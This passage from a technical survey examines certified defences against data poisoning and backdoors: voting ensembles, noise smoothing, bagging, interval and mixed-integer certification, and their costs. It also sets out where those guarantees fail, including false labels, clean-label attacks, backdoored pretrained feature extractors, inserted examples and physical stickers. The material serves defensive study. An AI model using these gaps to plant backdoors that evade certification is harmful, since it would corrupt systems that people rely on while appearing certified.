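| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 4 | 1.91 | 414 |

Increasing the ensemble from 1,000 models to 10,000 raises the label certificate from one flip to two. At this noise level, each further flip requires votes against the winning class to be nine times rarer, so the defender needs about nine times as many models, all voting for the same class. Certifying one flip takes 121 such models, two flips take 1,116 and three take 10,069, so an ensemble of 10,000 is 69 models short of certifying a third flip.

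For Gaussian noise, the same tenfold increase raises the total radius by 30%. If the attacker changes each image by a distance of 0.1, the certificate then covers 255 altered images instead of 151. Another tenfold increase adds only 0.31 to the radius.

Bagging gains almost nothing from more models, because its certificate depends on the winner's lead, which is already close to its maximum of 1. Even with infinitely many models, the limit here would be 414 examples, since more than half the bags must be clean.

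Increasing the noise raises the maximum number of label flips that can be certified, and it takes less compute than training more models, as long as the models still agree. At *q* = 0.4, a unanimous vote of 10,000 models certifies at least 36 flips instead of two.

When the models do not all agree, training more of them gives a tighter estimate of the winning label's share of the votes. Suppose that label gets exactly 95% of the votes at *q* = 0.1. This is above the 94.4% needed to certify one flip, but with 1,000 models the defender can prove a share of only about 92.5%, and with 10,000 about 94.3%. Certifying a single flip would take roughly 16,000 models.

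### One confidence level for many test inputs

Because the same models vote on every image, one unlucky set of models can cause errors on many images at once. Wang and colleagues divided α among the test inputs, which is valid however strongly these errors are correlated. Rose and Oprea also divide it by the number of classes. For MNIST, which has 10,000 test images and ten classes, this reduces an α of 0.001 to 0.001/(10,000 × 10), or 10⁻⁸.

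The stricter level weakens the guarantees only slightly. With 10,000 unanimous models, the provable vote share falls from 0.99931 to 0.99816. The Gaussian radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 1.60 to 1.45, and the label certificate stays at two flips. The number of models needed for a given ceiling on the provable vote share grows only with ln(1/α), so 2.7 times as many models would restore the original ceiling for all 10,000 images.

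The calculation assumes that nobody chose the test inputs after seeing the models. Someone who can query the finished models might search for an input on which they agree by luck, and the stated confidence would not apply to that input.

### Making each run cheaper

The linear method of Rosenfeld and colleagues needs only one fit, because a formula bounds the vote share. For other learners, the defender can reduce the compute each training run takes.

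Training on small bags reduces the computation needed for each model. For one set of MNIST experiments, Rose and Oprea trained each network on 100 images for 200 epochs, so each run processed 20,000 images, counting repeats. They also trained networks on all 60,000 noisy images, as RAB requires, for 20 epochs, or 1.2 million images per run. Training 10,000 bagged models therefore processes about as many images as 167 full runs. The saving in time may be smaller, because the bagged models used minibatches of 16 images instead of 128, and GPUs process small batches less efficiently.

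The saving was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the bags held 1,000 images. Each bagged run processed 200,000 images, while a run on the full dataset processed 500,000 in only ten epochs.

Partition voting takes even less compute when each model trains only on its own partition, because all the models together process each example once per epoch, as a single ordinary model would. The defender also does not need to estimate a vote share, so the finite-vote ceiling does not apply.

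Fine-tuning reduces the computation in a similar way. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 MNIST models on 60 images each, for a total of 60,000 images per epoch, the same number as in one epoch of training a single model on the whole dataset.

A defender can reduce computation further by freezing the pretrained network and training only a final layer on its features. When defending against label flipping, the features are the same in every noisy copy, so the defender computes them once and trains only a new final layer for each vote. If the attacker can alter images, the defender has to add noise to the images before extracting features, so the network must process every noisy image.

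Even then, freezing the features saves a lot of compute. Training the full network for 20 epochs takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes per image, and a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. The total equals about 60 forward passes per image, while computing frozen features takes one.

### Exact smoothing for nearest neighbors

A *K*-nearest-neighbor classifier, which returns the majority label among the *K* closest training examples, has no training phase. Weber and colleagues calculated its exact vote shares under Gaussian noise.

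The noise is independent across training examples, so the distances from the test input to the noisy examples are independent too. Each squared distance, divided by σ², follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which standard software can evaluate. Weber's group sorted the distances into a fixed number of levels, 200 in the experiments, and broke ties by the examples' order in the dataset.

Listing every possible set of neighbors would take too long. With 1,000 training examples and *K* = 3, there are about 166 million sets. The prediction depends only on the tally of labels, however, such as two spam and one legitimate, so the algorithm computes the probability of each tally:

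1. Choose one training example to be the farthest of the *K* neighbors, and fix its distance level.
2. For every other example, compute the probability that it is closer.
3. For each class, compute the probability that exactly the right number of examples are closer.
4. Multiply these probabilities together, and by the probability that the chosen example has the chosen distance level.
5. Add up the results over all examples and levels.

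Suppose *K* = 3 and the farthest neighbor is a spam email. For the three neighbors to include two spam emails and one legitimate email, exactly one other email of each kind must be closer. If two other spam emails are closer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the probability that exactly one of them is closer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If two legitimate emails are closer with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.34. The algorithm multiplies the product of these two probabilities, 0.17, by the probability that the chosen spam email is at the chosen level.

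For thousands of emails, step 3 keeps a table of the probabilities of zero, one, two or more closer examples and updates the table after adding each email, instead of going through the combinations one by one.

The total running time is at most proportional to *K*^(2+*C*)*n*²*LC*, where *K* is the number of neighbors, *n* the number of training examples, *L* the number of levels and *C* the number of classes, so doubling the training set quadruples this limit. For *K* = 1, a faster algorithm takes time proportional to *n*. For larger *K*, the limit grows exponentially with the number of classes, but it overstates the work. For example, the labels of three neighbors can be distributed among ten classes in only 220 ways.

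Because the vote share is exact, the certificate has no failure probability and no finite-vote ceiling. The defender has to repeat the calculation for each test input, and it took 2.5 seconds per input with *K* = 3. Certifying an input with neural networks took two to three times as long on MNIST and six to seven times as long on CIFAR-10.

The method did best on Spambase, a dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 numerical features each. The experiment used 1% of the data for training, or about 46 emails, with σ = 0.5 and triggers of norm 0.1. Smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy only from 98.7% to 98.4%. As in the image experiments, the researchers scored robustness only on inputs where the backdoor had fooled an ordinary classifier:

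| Trigger | Correct | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 54.6% | 36.4% |
| Four features | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Blended into all features | 58.3% | 41.7% |

The certified figures match 4/11, 4/12 and 5/12, which suggests that each row may be based on only about a dozen emails. Three methods that detect and remove poisoned examples got less than 10% right. They were at a disadvantage because they look for anomalies in a network's internal features, which a nearest-neighbor classifier doesn't have.

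Results on images were poor. Ordinary accuracy was 77.3% on MNIST and 18.8% on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy on the backdoored inputs never exceeded 2%. Distances between raw pixels don't reliably indicate whether two images show the same thing.

Distances between a pretrained network's features would be a better guide, but the noise and the radius would then apply to the features instead of the pixels. An attacker may be able to move an image's features a long way with a tiny change to its pixels, as the fish-and-dog attack did.

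### Bounding a single training run

A defender can avoid voting by calculating how far an attacker could shift the weights during one ordinary training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives each weight an interval containing every value that weight could have after any allowed attack. Each interval starts as a single number. At each training step, the method computes the smallest and largest possible gradients and widens the intervals accordingly.

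After training, the method classifies each test input using the intervals in place of exact weights. If every combination of weights within the intervals gives the same class, the certificate for that prediction holds with certainty. The same intervals work for all test inputs, and training with them typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

If the attacker can replace examples with anything, a single example's gradient could be arbitrarily large. The method therefore clips each coordinate of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. Suppose a minibatch has 100 examples, κ = 1, and every clean example has a gradient of 0.1 for some weight. If the attacker replaces two examples, the average gradient can be anywhere from (98 × 0.1 − 2)/100 = 0.078 to (98 × 0.1 + 2)/100 = 0.118. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight's interval widens by 0.004 in this step.

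The intervals never shrink, because each update computes the new lower bound from the lowest previous weight and the largest possible decrease, and the new upper bound from the highest previous weight and the smallest possible decrease. After 1,000 steps like this one, the interval is at least 4 wide, which is far larger than a typical weight. A network with such uncertain weights could predict almost anything. The actual growth is faster, because uncertain weights also make the next gradients uncertain.

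The calculation also allows for impossible attacks, in which the attacker poisons different examples for each weight and spends the whole budget again in every minibatch. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often required larger minibatches or fewer epochs. The bounds are especially loose for the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers with many classes. The width of the intervals is therefore a bigger obstacle for this method than computing time.

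Mixed-integer programming, which optimises over both yes-or-no and continuous variables, can give tighter bounds. But it needs roughly one yes-or-no variable per neuron for every example in every training step. A network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 100 steps on minibatches of 100, needs about two million.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) puts the attacker's choices, every training step and the test predictions into a single mixed-integer program. Solving it gives both the worst possible attack and an exact limit on the damage to the whole test set. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a valid but inexact limit.

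Their experiments used tiny models, each a single linear layer with four to ten input features, trained on 80 to 320 examples. The solver had one hour and eight processor threads for each problem. On a two-class dataset of 100 training points, it could prove that an attack was the worst possible only for up to five label flips. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

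Interval methods certified no test predictions in any of these experiments, which the researchers attribute to the small datasets. But the exact method becomes too slow with more data.

The interval and exact guarantees apply to one fixed set of initial weights and one fixed order of the training data, and they hold even if the attacker knows both. Smoothing can average over different initial weights and data orders, but its random draws must stay secret.

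### Training times and large models

Published figures on training time and hardware are sparse, and neither Weber and colleagues nor Rose and Oprea give any for their ensembles. At the speed that Hong's group reported, training 100,000 small CIFAR-10 models would take 17 days on one A100. Using 100,000 models instead of 10,000 would raise the highest possible Gaussian radius by less than a fifth.

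Weber's group and Saxena's group used networks no larger than pretrained ResNet-18s. Rose and Oprea trained their networks from scratch, but used nothing larger than a ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights. They list having to train thousands of models as a limitation, and suggest looking for more learners with closed-form solutions.

These experiments do not show how consistently large models would vote when trained with noise, but the cost can be estimated. If one pretraining run for a language model costs $1 million, 1,000 noisy runs cost $1 billion. Smoothing only the fine-tuning stage would cost far less, especially if most of the weights stay frozen, but the certificate would not cover poison in the pretraining text.

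## Which changes to the training set are covered

Each certificate holds for one kind of change to the data and gives no guarantee against other kinds. The table compares the main methods:

| Method | What the defender randomises | What the attacker may change | Measure of the change | Added or removed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Training labels | Training labels | Number of flips | No |
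| RAB (Weber and colleagues) | Training images | Training images | Euclidean length of the total change | No |
| Noise on everything (Wang and colleagues) | Training images, labels, test image | Any of these | Total number of changed pixels and labels | No |
| Bagging (Jia and colleagues) | Choice of examples | Everything in some examples | Number of examples | Yes |
| BagFlip (Zhang and colleagues) | Choice of examples, their features, optionally labels and test input | Features, optionally labels and test input | Number of examples, and of changed values in each | No |
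| Bagging with general noise (Rose and Oprea) | Choice of examples, features, labels, test input | Any of these | Number of examples, and separate limits for features, labels and test input | No |
| DP-SGD with test noise (Saxena and colleagues) | Minibatches, gradients, test input | Whole examples and the test input | Number of examples, and length of the change to the test input | Yes |
| Partition voting (Levine and Feizi) | Nothing | Everything in some examples | Number of examples | Yes |

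A real attack can combine several of these changes. A typical backdoor attacker puts a trigger on some training images, gives them false labels and later shows the model a test image with the same trigger.

### False labels in RAB's reference set

Weber and colleagues describe a backdoor attack on *r* of the *n* training examples. The attacker adds a pattern δ*ᵢ* to each of these images and changes its label from *yᵢ* to ỹ*ᵢ*. The poisoned training set is

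{(*xᵢ* + δ*ᵢ*, ỹ*ᵢ*) for *i* ≤ *r*} together with {(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) for *i* > *r*}.

RAB's certificate compares predictions from this set with predictions from a reference set in which every δ*ᵢ* is zero:

{(*xᵢ*, ỹ*ᵢ*) for *i* ≤ *r*} together with {(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) for *i* > *r*}.

With the patterns removed, the dataset still contains the attacker's labels. The paper sometimes accurately describes it as having "clean features", but elsewhere calls it "the clean training set", which is true only if the attacker changed no labels.

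Suppose a training set has 1,000 stop signs, and an attacker puts stickers on 300 of them and relabels those "speed limit". The reference set then has 300 ordinary stop signs labeled "speed limit". A five-nearest-neighbor classifier trained on it would misread about 16% of ordinary stop signs, assuming the five neighbors are a random sample of the stop signs. RAB can certify that the stickers made no difference to a prediction, but the false labels may still have caused a mistake.

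Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the system "can still be vulnerable to other types of poisoning attacks", such as label flipping. They suggest a single defence against backdoors and label flipping as future work. This treats label flipping as a separate attack, but it is usually part of a backdoor attack, and their own introduction describes backdoor attacks as involving both label flipping and changes to the images.

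The gap is harmless when the certified prediction is correct, but usually no one can check that once the system is deployed. There is also no gap for clean-label backdoors, because the attacker keeps the original labels and the reference set is clean.

Adding noise to the labels as well would close the gap only for small attacks. With two classes and *q* = 0.4, a unanimous vote of 10,000 models can certify a little over 60 label flips, far short of the 300 in the example. It can certify fewer if the attacker also changes images. Bagging avoids the problem because it counts altered examples, however the attacker changed their images and labels.

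### The trigger on the test image

RAB compares two models on a test image that already has the trigger. If the certificate holds, planting the trigger in the training images gave the attacker, in the paper's words, "no additional information". The trigger may still cause a mistake on its own. Bagging, partition voting and DP-SGD without test noise have the same limitation, since they also compare predictions on one fixed test input.

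A joint certificate compares the prediction for the clean test input after clean training with the prediction for the triggered input after poisoned training. Saxena and colleagues define it as a guarantee that the prediction stays the same for every training set within one stated distance and every test input within another. The certificate therefore also covers the trigger's direct effect on the prediction, but the defender has to add noise to the test input.

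RAB's general theorem allows for a joint certificate. If the defender also added independent Gaussian noise with the same σ to the test image, the trigger on that image would count as one more altered image. For a trigger of length ‖δ‖ in *r* training images, the total change would rise from ‖δ‖√*r* to ‖δ‖√(*r* + 1). With a budget of 1.16 and 100 altered training images, the limit on the trigger's length in each image would fall only from 0.1163 to 0.1157.

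The published method cannot use this result because it derives the test noise from the trained model's file. This makes the noise part of the function, so it cannot hide a change to the test image. For changes to the training set, Weber and colleagues' theorem gives the same radius formula whether the test noise is derived from the file or independent, although they expected independent noise to give "a less powerful bound".

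A trigger on the test image increases the possible shift in votes more with bagging, from 0.48 to 0.81 in the earlier example.

### Trigger sizes and the total budget

The triggers in RAB's main experiments had a norm of 0.1, although some tests in its appendix used a norm of 1.0. On MNIST, a trigger with a norm of 0.1 could change one pixel by about 25 of the 255 brightness levels, four pixels by about 13 levels each, or all 784 pixels by less than one level each. Switching one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1, and switching a 3 × 3 patch from black to white has a norm of √9, or 3.

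These norms are for a single image, while RAB's budget covers the whole training set. The table shows how many training images could contain each trigger under two budgets. The smaller budget, 1.16, comes from σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99% with two classes. The larger budget, 3.2, is the most that 10,000 models can certify at σ = 1.0.

| Trigger | Norm | Images covered, budget 1.16 | Images covered, budget 3.2 |
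|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, changed by 0.1 | 0.1 | 135 | about 1,020 |
| One pixel, black to white | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 × 2 patch, black to white | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 × 3 patch, black to white | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow sticker on a red sign, covering 1% of a 224 × 224 photograph | 22 | 0 | 0 |

With the smaller budget, the certificate does not cover a 3 × 3 patch in even one training image. If the patch appeared in 253 images, 2% of the zeros and ones in MNIST, the total change would be 48. Certifying against that change with 10,000 unanimous models would require a σ of about 15, or 15 times the range from black to white.

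RAB is therefore useful against attackers who edit image files and want an almost invisible trigger, but not against attackers who put stickers on real signs. A camera has to pick up the sticker under changing light, and a brightness change of 25 levels in one pixel would probably be lost in the camera's noise.

Patch size doesn't affect the guarantees from bagging, partition voting or DP-SGD, because they depend only on how many examples were altered. With bags of 100 drawn from 60,000 images, bagging can cover about 400 replaced examples, whether the attacker changed one pixel or all of them. Rose and Oprea's method limits both the number of altered examples and the size of each change, but in their MNIST tests the size limit had stopped helping by the time it reached a norm of 2, which is the norm of a white 2 × 2 patch.

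### Label certificates and clean-label attacks

Rosenfeld and colleagues claim that their label certificate can also be viewed as the first certified defence against clean-label attacks. They argue that altering an image until its features no longer match its label is "theoretically equivalent to changing the label".

Their proof does not support this claim. In the proof, the score of a test input is **α**ᵀ**y**, where **y** holds the training labels and the weights **α** depend on the matrix **X** of training features. Flipping a label changes one entry of **y**, and the proof treats **α** as fixed. But altering a training image changes a row of **X**, which can change every entry of **α**.

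In the earlier example, all 100 training labels are 1 and have equal weights of 0.01. The weights take this value if there is only one feature and it equals 1 for every training example and for the test input. Without regularisation, the score is the sum of feature times label, divided by the sum of the squared features, or 100/100 = 1. The classifier predicts label 1, and Algorithm 1 certifies that prediction against 14 label flips at *q* = 0.1.

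Suppose an attacker alters one training image so that its feature is 12, but leaves its label alone. The score becomes (99 + 12)/(99 + 144), or 0.46, which is below the threshold of 0.5. The smoothed prediction changes too, since label noise lowers the average score further. Altering one image has therefore changed a prediction that was certified against 14 label flips, although flipping that image's label instead would have lowered the score only to 0.99.

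The general smoothing argument does not show that label noise protects against changes to the images. Label noise leaves the images alone, so if two training sets contain different images, their noisy copies never coincide and can always be told apart. Weber and colleagues prove that vote shares alone cannot give a certificate in that case.

The claim is strongest for an attack that moves an image's features onto another class. In the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, the poisoned photograph has the features of a fish and the label "dog". Flipping that label to "fish" would make it match the features. If the prediction for the target fish has a certified radius of at least one flip, training on the poisoned set or the relabeled set gives the same prediction. The relabeled set is unlikely to make the model mistake a fish for a dog, because the poisoned photograph acts as one more fish in that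 set.

This is useful evidence against that attack, but the relabeled set is not the clean set because it still contains the altered photograph. The defender would also have to prove that replacing that photograph with the original leaves the prediction unchanged, and the label certificate does not cover that replacement. RAB has the opposite problem, because its reference set contains the original images but keeps the false labels.

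The claim is therefore an informal argument about one family of attacks, but not a certificate. Rosenfeld and colleagues list adding noise to inputs or features as future work for defending against other kinds of poisoning.

Limiting the size of the features could make a proof possible. If the feature in the example had to lie between −1 and 1, the most damaging value would be −1, and the score would fall to 0.98. The altered image would then do as much damage as two label flips. With many features, one image can matter much more if few other training images resemble it, so a proof would have to bound the change in **α** for the particular dataset.

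### Poisoned feature extractors

Rosenfeld and colleagues state that their certificates remain valid for arbitrary features. This is correct for label flips, since the proof does not require informative features. However, arbitrary features include those from a network that an attacker has poisoned.

Suppose an attacker trains a feature extractor that works normally unless an image contains a yellow square, in which case it outputs the features of a typical speed limit sign. A defender downloads the extractor and fits a linear classifier on correctly labeled signs. A stop sign with a yellow square then has the same **α** as the typical speed limit sign, so it gets the same prediction and certified radius. The certificate is valid because flipping a few labels would not change the prediction, but it doesn't protect against this attack, which leaves the labels unchanged.

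Backdoors can also survive further training. Gu and colleagues backdoored a network that recognizes US street signs, then retrained it on another task. The trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

The features can also be learned from much more data than the certificate covers. Rosenfeld and colleagues classified ones and sevens using features from a network trained on the other eight digits. The certificate covers the 13,007 labels of the ones and sevens, but not the roughly 47,000 labels used to train the network. For Dogfish, the certificate covers 1,800 labels, while the features were learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and their labels.

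An attacker who can only flip labels cannot influence features learned from unlabeled images, but one who can alter or add images might. A single poisoned image could then change the feature extractor, and therefore the features of every other image.

A backdoor in pretrained weights could be even more misleading with RAB. If all 1,000 models start from the same poisoned network and the backdoor survives a little fine-tuning, they may all vote for the attacker's class. The prediction would then get the largest radius that 1,000 models can certify. Adding noise to the fine-tuning images does not randomise the weights the models share.

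The defender can include the extractor in the certificate by training it from scratch on every noisy copy of the data, which takes much more computation. Otherwise, the extractor has to come from data and people that the attacker could not influence.

### Inserted examples

The methods marked "No" in the table's last column pair each example in one training set with an example in the other. Noise on images or labels cannot hide an extra example, because a noisy copy of 1,801 pictures always differs from a noisy copy of 1,800. Rose and Oprea explicitly exclude insertions and deletions.

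Yet inserting examples is often the easiest attack, since anyone can post a picture on the web or send an email. The fish-and-dog attack added one poisoned picture to a training set of 1,800. If the defender applied RAB to the resulting 1,801 pictures, it would compare them with a set that has the unaltered dog photograph in place of the poisoned one. The certificate could cover the attacker's changes to the pixels, but not the effect of adding the photograph.

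A defender can turn insertions into replacements by keeping the size of the training set fixed. For example, if a mail service always trains on the 10,000 most recent messages, an attacker who sends 50 messages also pushes 50 old ones out. For a learner that ignores the order of the examples, this is the same as replacing 50 messages. The certificate has to cover any change to each replaced example, since the new messages need not resemble the old ones. RAB and label-flip certificates do not cover such changes.

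Bagging, partition voting and DP-SGD handle insertions directly, but what counts as one change differs. With DP-SGD, a replacement counts as two changes. In partition voting, it depends on how the defender assigns examples:

- If the defender uses a hash of each example's content, an inserted example affects one partition, while a replacement can affect two. With 100 partitions and 90 votes for the winner in a two-class task, the certificate covers 39 insertions but only 19 replacements.
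- If the defender uses each example's position in a list, a replacement affects only one partition. But an insertion near the top of the list can move all the later examples into different partitions.

Saxena and colleagues count an insertion, a deletion or a substitution as a single change when they combine partition voting with test noise. Counting a substitution as one change is correct only if the new example lands in the same partition as the old one.

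### Stable predictions and correct predictions

All these guarantees concern whether a prediction would change, and a backdoor can make wrong predictions stable. Weber and colleagues illustrate this with figures from a test that combined RAB with DP-SGD. The models had to distinguish cats from dogs; σ was 1.0, and 10% of the training images contained a four-pixel trigger of norm 1.0.

On test images with the trigger, the smoothed classifier certified 68.7% of its predictions at a radius of 0.05. Of all predictions on these images, 28.6% were certified and correct, and 40.1% were certified but wrong. About 42% of the certified predictions were therefore correct.

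These certificates can all be valid, because the attack was far outside their range. It changed about 2,000 images by a total of 45, but at this noise level 200 models can certify a total change of at most 1.83, even when they all agree. The false labels may also have contributed to the errors, since RAB adds no noise to labels.

The same classifier was right on 61% of clean test images but only 32% of test images with the trigger. A defender who does not know the trigger can test only on clean images, which would not have revealed the full problem.
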